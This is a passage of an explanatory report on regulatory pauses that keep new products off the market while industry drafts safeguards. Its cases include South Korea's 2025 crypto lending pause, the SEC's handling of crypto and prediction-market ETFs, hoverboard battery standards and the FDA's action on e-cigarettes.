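# Regulatory pauses on new products while the industry drafts safeguards

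## What a pause pending industry safeguards is

In a pause pending industry safeguards, a regulator temporarily keeps a new kind of product off the market while the firms that want to sell it propose safety rules that the regulator can accept. Regulators have used versions of this arrangement in finance, energy, transport, food and consumer goods, and governments have begun to place pauses on AI products.

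South Korea's pause on crypto lending in 2025 lasted only seventeen days, but it illustrates nearly every part of the arrangement, including a firm breaking rules that its own trade association had helped write.

### South Korea's pause on crypto lending

In the summer of 2025, South Korea's cryptocurrency exchanges began to lend coins to their customers. Upbit opened its service on 4 July. Customers who put up won or coins as collateral could borrow up to 80% of its value in bitcoin, XRP or Tether, a coin pegged to the US dollar. Bithumb lent up to four times the collateral. The Block's *South Korea orders exchanges to halt crypto lending services* (2025) linked the launches to a bill from the ruling party that would allow exchanges to lend, so the firms seem to have started lending before a law they expected to pass.

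A customer who thinks a coin will fall can borrow it, sell it, and buy it back for less before the loan is due. If the price rises instead, the debt grows, and the exchange closes the position by force once the collateral no longer covers it. How large a rise that takes depends on the size of the loan. Someone with 1 million won of collateral who borrows and sells 4 million won of bitcoin has lost the whole collateral when bitcoin rises by 25%. With a loan of 800,000 won the price would have to rise by 125%. (Fees and safety margins bring the forced sale sooner in both cases.)

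The authorities published figures for one unnamed exchange. About 27,600 people used its lending service in the month from mid-June, for a total of 1.5 trillion won, or roughly $1.1 billion, and the exchange forcibly liquidated 3,635 of them, or 13%, as Kim (2025) reported in *Financial Authorities "Suspend New Operations of Virtual Asset Lending Service"*. The figures don't show how much these users lost or whether their loans were four times their collateral or 80% of it, which matters a good deal for choosing the right rule. The authorities also said that lending had affected people who had borrowed nothing, because a wave of selling after two exchanges began to lend Tether pushed its Korean price, usually higher than the price abroad, below the foreign price.

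Officials tried softer measures first. After a meeting with regulators in July, Upbit suspended its Tether lending and Bithumb stopped taking new applications, citing limited supply, according to Cha & Kwon's *Korean Regulators Flag Risks in Crypto Lending Services* (2025), a law firm's summary. On 31 July the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's top financial regulator, and the Financial Supervisory Service, which carries out inspections, set up a task force to write guidelines. It also included market experts, the exchanges, and the exchanges' association, the Digital Asset eXchange Alliance (DAXA). DAXA has five members, which together held over 95% of the domestic market, according to CoinGeek. The authorities also asked the exchanges to re-examine their riskiest services. Bithumb, meanwhile, resumed lending on stricter terms.

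The pause came on 19 August, when the FSC sent the exchanges a notice of "administrative guidance" asking them to suspend new lending until guidelines existed. Customers could still repay or extend existing loans. An official told Kim that if new lending continued to put users at risk, the authorities would turn to measures such as on-site inspections.

On 5 September the guideline took effect, and lending could resume under it. Financial News' *Financial Services Commission, Virtual Asset Lending 'Leverage Ban'* (2025) lists its main terms:

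- An exchange may not lend more than the value of the collateral, and it may not make loans that the customer repays at the coin's won value on the day of borrowing, since these could break the law on money lending.
- Fees may not exceed 20% a year.
- Only coins in the top 20 by market value, or coins traded on at least three won-based exchanges, are eligible. Coins under a trading caution are not.
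- An individual may borrow up to 30 million won at first, and up to 70 million with experience.
- First-time borrowers must take an online course and pass a test under DAXA's supervision.
- The exchange must lend from its own funds, must not route loans through third parties, and must warn a customer who is close to forced liquidation.

Products soon changed to fit the guideline fairly closely. Upbit relaunched on 8 September and lowered its maximum collateral from 50 million won to 37.5 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Virtual Asset Exchanges Launch and Revamp Lending Services*. At 80% of collateral, the largest possible loan is 30 million won, the guideline's first limit. Coinone opened a bitcoin-only service on 15 September with a fee of 0.05% a day, or 18.25% a year.

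The guideline is self-regulation in the sense that the industry signs and polices it, but regulators appear to have had a large part in deciding its contents. Accounts of who wrote it differ, even those from DAXA. In September 2025 DAXA described the guideline as the joint work of the FSC, the Financial Supervisory Service and itself. By November DAXA (2025) was describing a guideline that it had prepared with the authorities' support. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities Launch Virtual Asset TF to Establish Lending Service Guidelines*, the task force's agenda of 31 July covered whether to allow leverage, who should be able to borrow, which coins exchanges could lend, and what education and disclosure users needed. The finished guideline follows that agenda almost item by item. Its borrowing limits are based on the rules for individuals who short-sell shares, and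 its 20% ceiling is the maximum in other credit laws. The FSC also announced the text. Sinyoung Choi, a lawyer quoted in Cha & Kwon's *Partner Choi, "New Guidelines Regulate Crypto Lending"* (2026), called the guideline formally self-regulatory but likely to work as a de facto market standard, because supervisors back it.

Upbit stopped lending during the seventeen-day pause, but Bithumb may not have. After the guidance arrived, Bithumb cut its maximum loan from four times the collateral to two, which suggests that it kept the service open in some form, though it could have changed the terms while lending was suspended. On 23 September DAXA warned Bithumb that it had been breaching the guideline's rules on scope and lending limits since the day they took effect, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DAXA Issues 'Warning' to Bithumb's Virtual Asset Lending Service*. The guideline did not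 allow loans of twice the collateral.

The FSC promised in September 2025 to turn the guideline into law, but fifteen months later it had not done so. The government published a draft law on digital assets on 24 November 2026, and the National Assembly held a hearing on it on 3 December. Park (2026) reported in *Lawmakers of Both Parties Criticise Digital Asset Bill at Hearing* that lawmakers from both sides questioned the bill's ownership limits for exchanges and its preference for banks as issuers of won-pegged coins. These two disputes, neither of which concerns lending, have held up the bill. According to Edaily's *Digital Asset Bill Hearing on 3 December* (2026), the law is expected to apply only from early 2028, even if it is promulgated early in 2027.

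It is also uncertain how much the law will settle about lending. The draft would turn some of the exchanges' self-regulation into public rules. *20% Cap on Exchange Owners, Banks to Lead Stablecoins* (Yoon, 2026) names order execution, coin listings and market surveillance, but not loans. According to Yoon's companion report, *Key Issues Left to the Enforcement Decree*, an FSC official said the range of products exchanges may offer, including leveraged ones, would get a separate review. The interim text, which took five weeks to write, may therefore govern the market for more than two years.

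### The working parts

A pause pending industry safeguards needs a *power*, meaning a legal or practical means of keeping the product off the market. Korea's legal power to pause crypto lending was weak. The law on protecting crypto users, in force since 2024, had no clear rules on lending, and the FSC relied on guidance, which is a request. The request had force because the FSC also supervises the exchanges and could send inspectors. It sent inspectors from the Financial Supervisory Service to exchanges before the guideline came out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Implemented as DAXA Self-Regulation* (2025).

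The *product class* is the set of products that a pause covers, as the regulator defines it. In Korea, it was new coin lending by exchanges. That definition covered both Upbit's cautious loans and Bithumb's aggressive ones, but not existing loans. How the regulator defines the class affects *leakage*, the movement of buyers or sellers to products, firms or countries that the pause does not reach. The guideline's ban on lending through third parties guards against one kind of leakage, but it does not stop Koreans from seeking four-times loans on foreign exchanges.

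The *drafting body* writes the *safeguards draft*, the rules, code or technical standard that the industry offers to have the pause lifted. It is often a trade association, but it can also be a standards committee, a consortium or a single firm. DAXA had recent experience drafting industry rules. From February to May 2025, it had worked with the Financial Supervisory Service and the exchanges, again through a task force, on a code for computer failures and compensation, published as *가상자산사업자의 IT 안정성 강화 및 이용자 보호를 위한 자율규제 마련* [Establishing self-regulation to strengthen virtual asset providers' IT stability and protect users] (2025).

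*Review* is the regulator's examination of that draft. In a simple version of the process, the industry submits a text and the regulator accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. Korea's regulators were present during drafting, so drafting and review happened at the same time. This saves time, but it leaves nobody independent of the drafting whose job is to find faults in the text.

Last, the *lifting condition* is what someone must show or do before the pause ends. The FSC required that guidelines exist. It did not require a trial period or evidence that fewer borrowers would face liquidation under the new terms. One of the safeguards was not ready when the pause ended. DAXA opened its education platform on 30 November and made the one-hour course and test compulsory from 1 December, nearly three months after Upbit resumed lending. A condition that requires a document is quick to meet and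 easy to verify, but meeting it does not show that the document protects anyone. The Korean pause ended before there was any evidence of whether the guidelines did.

During the pause, each firm bears a *cost of delay*, the money it loses for every month its product is off the market. The Korean exchanges' delay lasted seventeen days, so their cost was presumably small. In other industries the delay can last years, and its cost explains much of how firms behave.

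### How it differs from its neighbours

A permanent ban has no lifting condition, so it ends only if the government changes its mind. South Korea has one in the same market. The FSC has forbidden initial coin offerings, the sale of newly created coins to the public, since 2017, as Segye Ilbo's *Exchange Owners' Stakes Limited to 20%* notes, and the 2026 draft law would allow them. For nine years Korean firms got around the ban by setting up foundations abroad, issuing coins there and then listing them at home. A pause can also become a ban for some products. The lending pause covered the whole product class, but the guideline let only part of it back, and loans above the value of the collateral remain banned indefinitely.

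A recall covers a model or batch that has already reached buyers and has a particular defect, and the maker repairs, replaces or refunds it. The Korean pause, by contrast, left customers' existing loans in place and applied to every exchange, whether or not its own loans had harmed anyone. A regulator uses a pause when the problem seems to lie in the kind of product, or in the lack of rules for it, so that fixing one firm's version would leave the others unchanged.

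Standing pre-market approval looks more like a pause, because the product also stays off the market until a regulator is satisfied. But the law sets out in advance what an applicant must submit, each firm applies separately, and approval for one firm does not open the market to its rivals. Under the Korean draft law, for example, an issuer of won-pegged coins would need a licence and then, for each coin, the FSC's approval of a plan covering the quantity issued and the management of reserves. A pause usually begins when no such procedure exists, and it ends for the whole industry once a single set of safeguards is accepted. It can also lead to an approval regime if legislators later write the interim rules into law.

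A firm can also impose a pause on itself. In July 2025 an FSC official said that Upbit had ended its Tether lending because of the company's own legal issues, according to Financial News' *Financial Services Commission "Upbit 'Tether Lending'... Suspended Due to Legal Issues"* (2025). AI developers have also paused voluntarily. A firm that does so can resume whenever it chooses, and its competitors need not follow. But voluntary pauses can be hard to distinguish from those imposed by regulators. Upbit stopped just after a meeting with its regulators, which probably influenced its decision.

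### Why ask the firms at all

It may seem odd to let the sellers of a risky product propose its safety rules. The usual case for it rests on knowledge. An exchange can see who borrows, how fast positions fail, and how much selling the market in a given coin can absorb before the price moves. A regulator looking in from outside sees less of this and sees it later. If it writes the rules alone it may permit something dangerous because it did not know where the danger was, or forbid something harmless for the same reason. Asking the firms to draft brings their knowledge into the text, and the pause gives them a reason to share it. (Legal scholars call a rule that is deliberately unwelcome to the better-informed side, so that it will reveal what it knows in order to escape, a *penalty default*.)

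The Korean case supports this argument only in part. The FSC already had one exchange's liquidation figures, had noticed the fall in Tether's price, and could borrow its limits from the stock market, but it lacked a law. *Parties Differ on Digital Asset Basic Act* (Jeon, 2026) reports that officials began work on the digital assets bill in January 2025 and still had no government draft 22 months later. A text in DAXA's name could take effect immediately. A regulator may therefore turn to industry drafting because it lacks information, or because it lacks authority and time. The second motive gives much less reason to expect the firms' involvement to improve the rules.

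Firms may write rules to suit themselves, either by making them weak or by making them strict where that hurts someone else, such as a newcomer or a rival with a different product. The Korean guideline gives some grounds for suspicion. A coin outside the top 20 becomes eligible for lending if three won-based exchanges trade it, and the exchanges decide which coins to list, so DAXA's members can make more coins eligible by listing them. The ban on loans above the collateral took away Bithumb's main selling point and left Upbit's 80% loans largely intact. None of this proves that anyone skewed the guideline in their own favor. Regulators had objected to leverage from the start, and a cautious official writing the rules alone would also have limited it.

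DAXA publicly reprimanded Bithumb, one of its largest members, eighteen days after the guideline took effect. That speed is some evidence that DAXA is not just a front for the industry. But the penalty was light. Bithumb had to post the details of its violation, the recommended corrections and a notice to users on its website, and DAXA said it might adjust the sanctions if Bithumb did not promptly fix the problems.

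## The legal powers that keep a product off the market

South Korea's FSC halted new crypto lending with a request that the exchanges could not easily refuse. Other regulators have firmer powers, which differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Some laws keep a product off the market until an official approves it, while others let it go on sale unless an official objects in time. If the product is already legal, the regulator has to write a new rule or persuade firms to wait.

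### Withholding approval

A regulator is strongest where the law forbids selling a product without a licence or approval, because it can keep the product off the market from the first day without proving it dangerous. In 2010, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets and investment funds, put off considering applications from funds that relied heavily on derivatives.

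Deadlines and court review give firms some protection. An American exchange that wants to list a new kind of product usually needs the SEC to approve a change to the exchange's rules, and the SEC has at most 240 days to decide. If it refuses, it must explain why in an order that a federal appeals court can review.

The asset manager Grayscale used this route after the SEC refused in June 2022 to let shares of its bitcoin trust trade on the exchange NYSE Arca. The SEC said the exchange had not shown that it could prevent fraud and manipulation. Grayscale argued that manipulation of bitcoin would equally affect products that held bitcoin futures (contracts on bitcoin's future price), which the SEC had already let exchanges list. In August 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the refusal because the SEC had failed to explain why it treated the two kinds of product differently.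 The court did not order the SEC to approve the trust, and the SEC could have looked for a better reason to refuse, but in January 2024 it approved Grayscale's product and several rivals.

### Stopping an automatic clock

The SEC once had a similar hold over exchange-traded funds (ETFs), funds whose shares investors buy and sell on an exchange like ordinary stock. Until 2019 each sponsor needed an individual exemption from parts of fund law. The SEC then adopted a general rule that an ETF could rely on if it met standard conditions, as the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA (2026), recounts in a letter to the SEC. The number of ETFs rose from almost 1,900 in 2019 to over 4,600 in 2025. A fund that meets the conditions can also list without a separate application from the exchange, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026). (Grayscale's trust was not a fund of this kind, which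 is why it needed one.)

To launch a new ETF, a fund company now typically files an amendment that adds the fund to a legal entity the company has already registered. The amendment takes effect automatically on the 75th day after filing, and the company can then sell the fund. In the early 1990s the SEC proposed to deny new funds this automatic treatment. Commenters replied that companies needed to know the date in advance to launch a fund successfully, so in 1994 the SEC kept the automatic treatment but lengthened the wait from 60 days to 75 to give its staff more time.

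The SEC can halt a fund's registration only on certain grounds. It may suspend an amendment that appears incomplete or inaccurate in some material respect. Once the registration has taken effect, it may issue a stop order if the registration contains a false statement or omits something important. The sponsor is entitled to a hearing on a stop order and can appeal to a federal court. The commissioners can also review decisions that SEC staff make on their behalf, under a procedure that the SEC (2025) amended in September 2025.

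Both powers concern what a fund tells its investors. American securities law lets people buy bad investments as long as the seller describes them honestly, so the SEC has little basis for objecting to a fund that clearly warns it may lose everything. SIFMA suggests that the SEC could also suspend a fund that cannot carry out its strategy, but that would stop few products. Still, a sponsor can't treat the SEC's silence as approval, because the SEC has warned since 1980 that a sponsor whose filing takes effect unopposed bears the risk of later action.

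### Temporary product-intervention rules

When a harmful product is already on sale, a regulator can't stop it by refusing approval. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can instead make a product-intervention rule, which restricts or bans sales of a whole class of products. It normally has to consult the public and publish a cost-benefit analysis first. In an urgent case its board may skip both steps, but the rule then lasts at most twelve months, and the FCA can't simply renew it.

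The FCA first used the shortcut in 2014. In August it announced that from October firms could not sell contingent convertible bonds to ordinary retail investors. These bonds are a type of bank debt that can lose its value when the bank gets into trouble. From January 2020 the FCA banned the mass marketing of speculative "mini-bonds", after the collapse of London Capital & Finance, which had sold such bonds to thousands of small savers. Both times the FCA spent the year consulting on permanent restrictions, which replaced the temporary rule when it expired. The deadline puts pressure on the regulator, because the product comes back if it does nothing. The FCA writes the permanent rule, and the industry can comment on it.

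A firm can ask the High Court to review such a rule, though the case may take up much of the twelve months. How quickly a challenge is decided depends on the court as much as on the regulator. In the United States, a federal judge blocked the government's 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling within a month.

In July 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority banned the sale of binary options to retail investors across the EU, but only for three months, and it had to renew the ban three times while national regulators put their own bans in place. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The products at the center of the SEC's 2026 pause work the same way.

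### Letters and requests

A regulator can send an informal request in a day because it needs no vote, hearing or formal finding, but firms are not legally required to comply. American courts will generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request usually does not meet that test. A firm that complies has nothing to appeal, so one that wants a ruling has to refuse and wait for the regulator to act against it.

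The SEC's staff kept funds that would invest in cryptocurrency off the market this way. On 18 January 2018 Dalia Blass, the head of the division that oversees funds, sent about thirty questions to two trade associations, SIFMA and the Investment Company Institute. She asked how a fund would value its coins each day, store them safely and cope with manipulated prices, and whether it could sell them fast enough to repay investors who wanted to leave. She wrote that sponsors should not try to register such funds until the industry had answered satisfactorily, and that her staff had asked sponsors with pending filings to withdraw them. If a sponsor still used the rules that let a filing take effect automatically, the staff would consider recommending a stop order.

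The 2018 letter came fairly close to a pause pending industry safeguards. It covered a class of products, trade associations could answer for the industry, and there was a loose condition for lifting the pause. But the staff alone would judge whether an answer was satisfactory, and the SEC never published a standard for crypto funds to meet. The pause faded without a definite end. In the summer of 2021 a sponsor filed for a fund holding bitcoin futures, the SEC let the 75 days run out, and trading began in October, three years and nine months after the letter. Grayscale, by contrast, got a court ruling fourteen months after the SEC rejected its product. It could sue because the SEC had refused in a formal order, whereas the sponsors who heeded the 2018 letter had no refusal to challenge.

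### The SEC's pause on prediction-market funds

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket sell event contracts, which pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. In February 2026 three fund companies, Roundhill, Bitwise and GraniteShares, filed to put these bets into ETFs. According to Bartmann, a lawyer at K&L Gates, the first funds would track which party won the House and Senate in 2026 and the presidency in 2028, holding either the contracts or swaps tied to them. Other proposed funds covered layoffs in the technology industry and whether the United States would enter a recession. A fund that bought "yes" contracts at 60 cents each would gain two-thirds on its investment if the event happened and lose all of it if it didn't.

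Roundhill planned to launch its prediction-market ETFs on Tuesday 5 May, and GraniteShares had named 8 May for its own unless it filed again to extend the date, according to The Daily Upside's *Will Prediction-Market ETFs Launch This Week?* Neither company launched its funds. SEC staff had asked for more information about how the funds would work and what the issuers would tell investors, two people familiar with the matter said in The Standard's *US SEC review delays first prediction-market ETFs*.

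The sponsors agreed to wait without a suspension order. SEC rules let a fund postpone its own effective date by filing a short amendment, but only by up to thirty days at a time, so a sponsor that agrees to a long delay has to keep agreeing. The SEC had reason to prefer this approach, since its formal powers concern disclosure and the filings already described the risks bluntly. Roundhill warned of "catastrophic" losses, and Bitwise told investors that they could lose "substantially all" of their money. The sponsors need the SEC's staff to review every other fund they launch, and they would have risked later action if they had let the filings take effect. Both considerations probably influenced them more than the wording of the request.

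At first the delay looked short. The Bloomberg analyst Eric Balchunas called it a "rain delay" in The Daily Upside's *Why Prediction-Market ETFs Got Stuck in an SEC 'Rain Delay'*, and expected it to be far shorter than the decade that bitcoin funds had taken. Then on 20 May the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, made the pause public in *Statement On Novel Exchange-Traded Funds (ETFs)* (2026). He wrote that "novel products raise novel questions," thanked the sponsors for their willingness to wait, and announced that his staff would seek the public's views. The delay covered about 24 funds and had no end date, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC chief Atkins signals caution on prediction market ETFs* (2026).

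On 30 June, the SEC published a request for comment on "novel" ETFs in general, including funds that hold crypto, use heavy leverage or follow a single stock. Much of the request dealt with the SEC's own procedures. According to *SEC Requests Public Comment on Novel Exchange-Traded Funds* (Fuller, Gluck and colleagues, 2026), the SEC asked whether 75 days was long enough for such funds and whether the clock should stop automatically when a sponsor fails to answer staff comments. It also asked whether it should be able to delay a fund on its own initiative, subject to limits or notice, a power it had just managed without.

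The SEC also asked whether a fund that invests mainly in things other than securities is an "investment company", a question that could matter more to the prediction-market funds. If such a fund isn't one, it can't use the ETF rule or the timetable that goes with it, and it might need an exchange to apply on its behalf, as Grayscale did. The SEC could then go back to blocking funds by withholding approval.

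Comments on the SEC's *Request for Comment on Novel ETFs* closed on 31 August, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The docket lists responses from NYSE, Grayscale, Charles Schwab, the trading firm Jane Street and the advocacy group Better Markets, among others. According to Law360's *ETF Issuers Urge SEC To Focus On Risk Over Novelty*, exchanges and issuers mostly wanted the SEC to apply its existing rules, while consumer groups strongly opposed funds based on sports or election bets.

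SIFMA, arguing for the industry, opposed any new power to delay funds, partly because it saw no workable way to define "novel". A precise definition would soon be out of date, since bond index ETFs were once novel too, while a vague one would leave SEC staff to decide case by case which products faced extra scrutiny. SIFMA also feared that longer reviews would draw the staff into judging whether a fund was a good investment, which Congress had not asked them to do.

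Many opponents wanted that judgment. Sarah Keohane Williamson, who runs FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investing, called the funds a "zero-expected-return wager" and asked the SEC not to give them the advantages of an ETF. American Banker reported that most of the early letters from individuals also objected to speculation. These opponents and SIFMA disagree about the SEC's job. If it is to ensure honest disclosure, the SEC should allow a well-labeled bet. If the SEC may keep gambling out of ordinary brokerage accounts, better labels won't help, and it probably needs a different legal basis from the one it has.

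By 19 November the SEC had still not decided. Applicants and others were discussing how the funds would operate, the analyst Eric Balchunas said in EconoTimes' *Eric Balchunas Says Prediction-Market ETF Review Remains Undecided* (2026), and he took the focus on mechanics rather than ethics as a mildly good sign for approval. In June, the investment bank TD Cowen expected the consultation to lead the SEC to permit a wider range of funds, perhaps as soon as 2027, according to The Block's *SEC opens ETF rule review following crypto fund surge, prediction markets push* (2026). The midterm elections took place on 3 November without the funds that sponsors had designed around them. The sponsors may still be able to launch the funds later, since The Standard had described them as able to roll into the next election.

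Regulators have allowed similar bets elsewhere. On 13 October the SEC approved a proposal from the exchange Cboe to list options that pay $1 if a company's reported revenue, iPhone sales or similar figure reaches a set level, according to the law firm Katten's *SEC Approval Opens The Door To Event-Based Trading In The Securities Markets* (2026). The SEC evidently has no general objection to yes-or-no payoffs, though these options fit into existing rules on margin, surveillance and customer accounts. On 4 December the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the event contracts, approved a rule that will limit contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). That gives the funds a clearer idea of what they could hold, but the SEC could still block them.

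The SEC's pause only partly fits the arrangement in this report, because it was an open consultation. The SEC kept a product class off the market and asked the industry to share what it knew, but it did not ask the sponsors or a trade association to draft safeguards, and it set no condition for lifting the pause. A sponsor that wanted to end the pause early therefore had no document to offer.

### Whether regulators should rely on threats

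Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011), by which he meant public warnings, letters and speeches in which an agency tells firms what it will do if they go ahead. When a new technology or business model appears, Wu argued, an agency has two poor formal choices. It can make a rule early, when it knows little, and may then be stuck with a bad one, because rules are slow to change and the firms that benefit will defend them. Or it can wait, and find that the industry now depends on a harmful practice. A threat lets the agency influence firms while it is still learning, and the agency can easily drop it if it proves mistaken.

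Wu supported agency threats only in periods of high uncertainty. He thought the agency should go back to ordinary rules once an industry settles down. He also responded to the complaint that threats escape the courts. He argued that a firm that thinks a threat is unlawful can ignore it, which forces the agency either to back down or to start a formal proceeding that a court can review.

Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, argued in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that agencies that begin tentatively tend to stay that way. His main example was the US Food and Drug Administration's policy on medical software, which the agency issued in draft in 1987, never completed, and withdrew in 2005. By then, software had become far more complex and more important to patients' safety. Firms get used to weak oversight and invest on the assumption that it will continue,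 while a threat that an agency never carries out loses its force. Cortez preferred early binding rules, with expiry dates or other time limits to contain the damage if they prove wrong. He accepted threats as a short-term step toward such rules.

Wu's argument is strongest if an early rule is hard to undo, and an expiry date removes much of that difficulty. The FCA's temporary rules work much as Cortez recommended. The regulator can act quickly on limited knowledge, but it has a year to produce something better. The SEC has no equivalent for ETFs, and Cortez's remedy is of limited use to an agency whose legislature has not given it the power.

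The 2018 crypto letter supports Cortez's argument about delay, though he worried that informal regulation would leave a dangerous product on the market with too little oversight. The letter instead kept a product off the market for years, and no one ever had to justify the decision in a form a court could review. Wu's safeguard did little there, because a sponsor that defied the agency risked a stop order from the regulator that reviews all its other funds. In Wu's favor, the SEC avoided writing a crypto-fund rule in 2018 that it might have regretted by 2021, and its staff could relax their position without repealing anything.

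In 2026 the SEC moved from private requests to a public consultation in about two months. This is closer to what Cortez wanted, but the SEC still set no deadline for a decision. A formal power to delay funds, with a time limit and written reasons, would give sponsors a deadline and reasons they could challenge. SIFMA nevertheless asked the SEC to rely on its existing tools, which it said include public statements of concern.

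## Which products are covered and where demand goes instead

SIFMA told the SEC that no workable definition of a "novel" fund existed. Every regulator that pauses a product faces a similar problem, because firms can keep selling whatever the definition leaves out. In 2016 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) treated hoverboards as dangerous if they failed to meet a private fire-safety standard. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) targeted flavored e-cigarettes that used a cartridge, and teenagers' use of disposable ones rose sharply.

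### Three ways to define a product class

A regulator can define the class by technology, naming a design or a component. FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Other Deemed Products* (2020) uses the cartridge or pod, meaning any small enclosed unit of liquid that fits into an e-cigarette. An inspector or a shopkeeper can apply this definition by looking at the product. But it covers careful and careless makers alike, and a firm can escape it by selling a similar product with a different design. One commenter told the FDA that a single popular brand had caused the rise in youth use, and that the agency should act against that brand and leave other cartridges alone. That would have spared more firms, but rivals could have copied the brand's product.

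Regulators can instead define the covered products by the harm they risk or cause. The same FDA policy covers any e-cigarette whose marketing is likely to promote use by minors. Its examples include packaging that looks like a juice box and devices promoted as easy to hide from parents. A firm can't escape this definition by redesigning the device. But officials have to judge products one at a time, often after the harm has appeared, and a cautious firm may withdraw a harmless product because it can't predict their judgment.

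The regulator can also define the class as every product that fails a named standard. This definition also sets the condition for lifting the pause, so firms know exactly what they have to do. But it covers safe products whose makers haven't paid for the tests, and it misses any danger the standard doesn't test for.

The regulator must also decide what to do about products already on sale or in customers' hands. Korea's FSC let existing crypto loans continue, which spared borrowers a forced repayment but left them exposed to the risk that had prompted the pause. Sometimes the regulator has little choice, as with AI models that anyone has been able to download. Exempting products already on sale is more questionable than exempting those customers already own, because it protects the firms that caused the problem from new competitors.

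### Hoverboards and UL 2272

Hoverboards, or self-balancing scooters, are two-wheeled boards that run on lithium-ion batteries. Between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, the CPSC received reports of 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states, which destroyed two homes and a car. On 18 February, Howell (2016), the acting head of its compliance office, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers. He said that boards that did not meet the UL 2272 standard posed an unreasonable risk of fire, that his staff considered them defective, and that the agency might seize them at the border or seek a recall.

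UL 2272 came from Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that writes safety standards and tests products against them. The company had announced the first version earlier that month, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Tells Hoverboard Companies to Comply with UL Outline* (2016), so manufacturers had designed the boards then on sale before the standard existed. The standard remained voluntary after Howell's letter, but sellers who ignored it could lose their stock.

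The UL 2272 tests cover the electrical drive train and the combination of battery and charger. According to the legal blog Product Law Perspective, the concern was that use and abuse of a board could short-circuit the battery and start a fire. Howell also told sellers that their batteries must pass separate tests for transporting lithium batteries. UL 2272 does not assess a board's overall safety, so a certified board can still throw its rider.

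Stopping new sales would have left hundreds of thousands of boards in people's homes. In July 2016 ten firms recalled about 501,000 of them after at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, smoking or catching fire, according to CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). The remedy depended on who had made the board. Swagway, which accounted for 267,000, offered a repair or a credit toward a model certified to UL 2272, according to CPSC's *Swagway Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards* (2016). Hoverboard LLC initially offered replacements for its 70,000 boards but later went out of business, and CPSC's *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards* (2016) now lists no remedy. The CPSC also persuaded Alibaba to require certificates for hoverboards that outside sellers listed on two of its online marketplaces, which made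 it harder for uncertified boards to reach American buyers by mail.

The CPSC counted 283 fire or overheating incidents between December 2015 and 2 February 2018, according to a second letter to the industry (Kaye, 2018). There were about 10 a month after Howell's letter, against 20 a month in the eleven weeks before it. The later total includes boards that overheated without catching fire, so fires alone may have fallen by more than half. But the earlier weeks included Christmas. Tark (2026) found in *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns* that December and January account for 28% of a year's emergency-room visits for hoverboard injuries, so a high count that winter was likely anyway.

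Kaye wrote that the incidents "overwhelmingly" involved boards that did not comply with UL 2272. One of these boards was involved in a house fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, that killed two children in March 2017. The predominance of noncompliant boards is some evidence that the standard works, but it would be stronger if the CPSC had said how many boards of each kind people owned. If most boards in use were still noncompliant, most fires would have involved them even if certification did nothing.

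Deaths continued, and Tark counted eleven in five hoverboard battery fires from 2017 to 2024. His yearly totals imply that at least seven of them occurred in 2020 or later. Old boards that nobody returned may partly explain these deaths, though Tark doesn't report whether the boards met the standard. Emergency-room visits for all hoverboard injuries fell from about 22,900 in 2017 to 10,600 in 2024. UL 2272 doesn't prevent falls, so that decline probably means that people were riding less, which would also reduce fires.

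Injuries on other electric vehicles rose over the same years. Emergency-room visits for e-scooters went from about 10,500 to 79,300, and visits for e-bikes reached 59,200 in 2024. Battery fires involving the two products killed 34 people. Most of the growth in injuries must have come from people who would not have bought a hoverboard, because children aged 5 to 14 account for 68% of hoverboard injuries but only 16% of e-scooter injuries and 8% of e-bike injuries.

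The definition was also too narrow because the danger lay in lithium-ion batteries, and the CPSC had acted on only one product that contained them. Underwriters Laboratories widened UL 2272 to "personal e-mobility devices" in November 2016, but Kaye's 2018 letter still addressed only hoverboard sellers. In December 2022, CPSC staff wrote to more than 2,000 manufacturers and importers, including those of e-scooters and e-bikes, and cited a separate UL standard for e-bikes.

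### The FDA's demand to five e-cigarette makers

Under a rule that took effect in August 2016, a new e-cigarette needs the FDA's authorization before anyone may sell it. The FDA chose not to enforce this against products on the market on 8 August 2016, and in 2017 it gave their makers until 2022 to apply. This exemption favored firms that had entered early. It also gave them a reason not to improve their products, because the law treats a device with a changed design or ingredients as a new product, and the exemption would not have covered it.

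In late 2017 the FDA began receiving many more complaints about e-cigarettes, most of them about minors. On 12 September 2018 it gave the makers of Juul, Vuse, Blu, MarkTen XL and Logic 60 days to submit plans to curb youth use. These brands made up more than 97% of the US market. According to CSP Daily News, the FDA said that if the plans fell short, it might make the firms remove some or all of their flavored products from the market until it had authorized them. All five brands used cartridges. National Law Review's *FDA Enforcement Blitz Combats Underage Use* reported that FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said youth use seemed greatest among cartridge products, not refillable tanks.

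This was not yet a pause, because everything stayed on sale while the firms wrote. By the FDA's account, they proposed to:

- send mystery shoppers to check whether stores asked for identification;
- penalize retailers that sold to minors, through their contracts;
- use outside services to verify the ages of online customers;
- limit how much one customer could buy in a given period.

These measures all concern who can buy an e-cigarette, and none makes the product less attractive to a teenager who gets one from an older friend.

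The National Youth Tobacco Survey measures each year how many American students have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days. The FDA's policy document gives the results for 2017 to 2019, and *E-cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Neff and colleagues, 2020) gives the 2020 results and the figures on disposables.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
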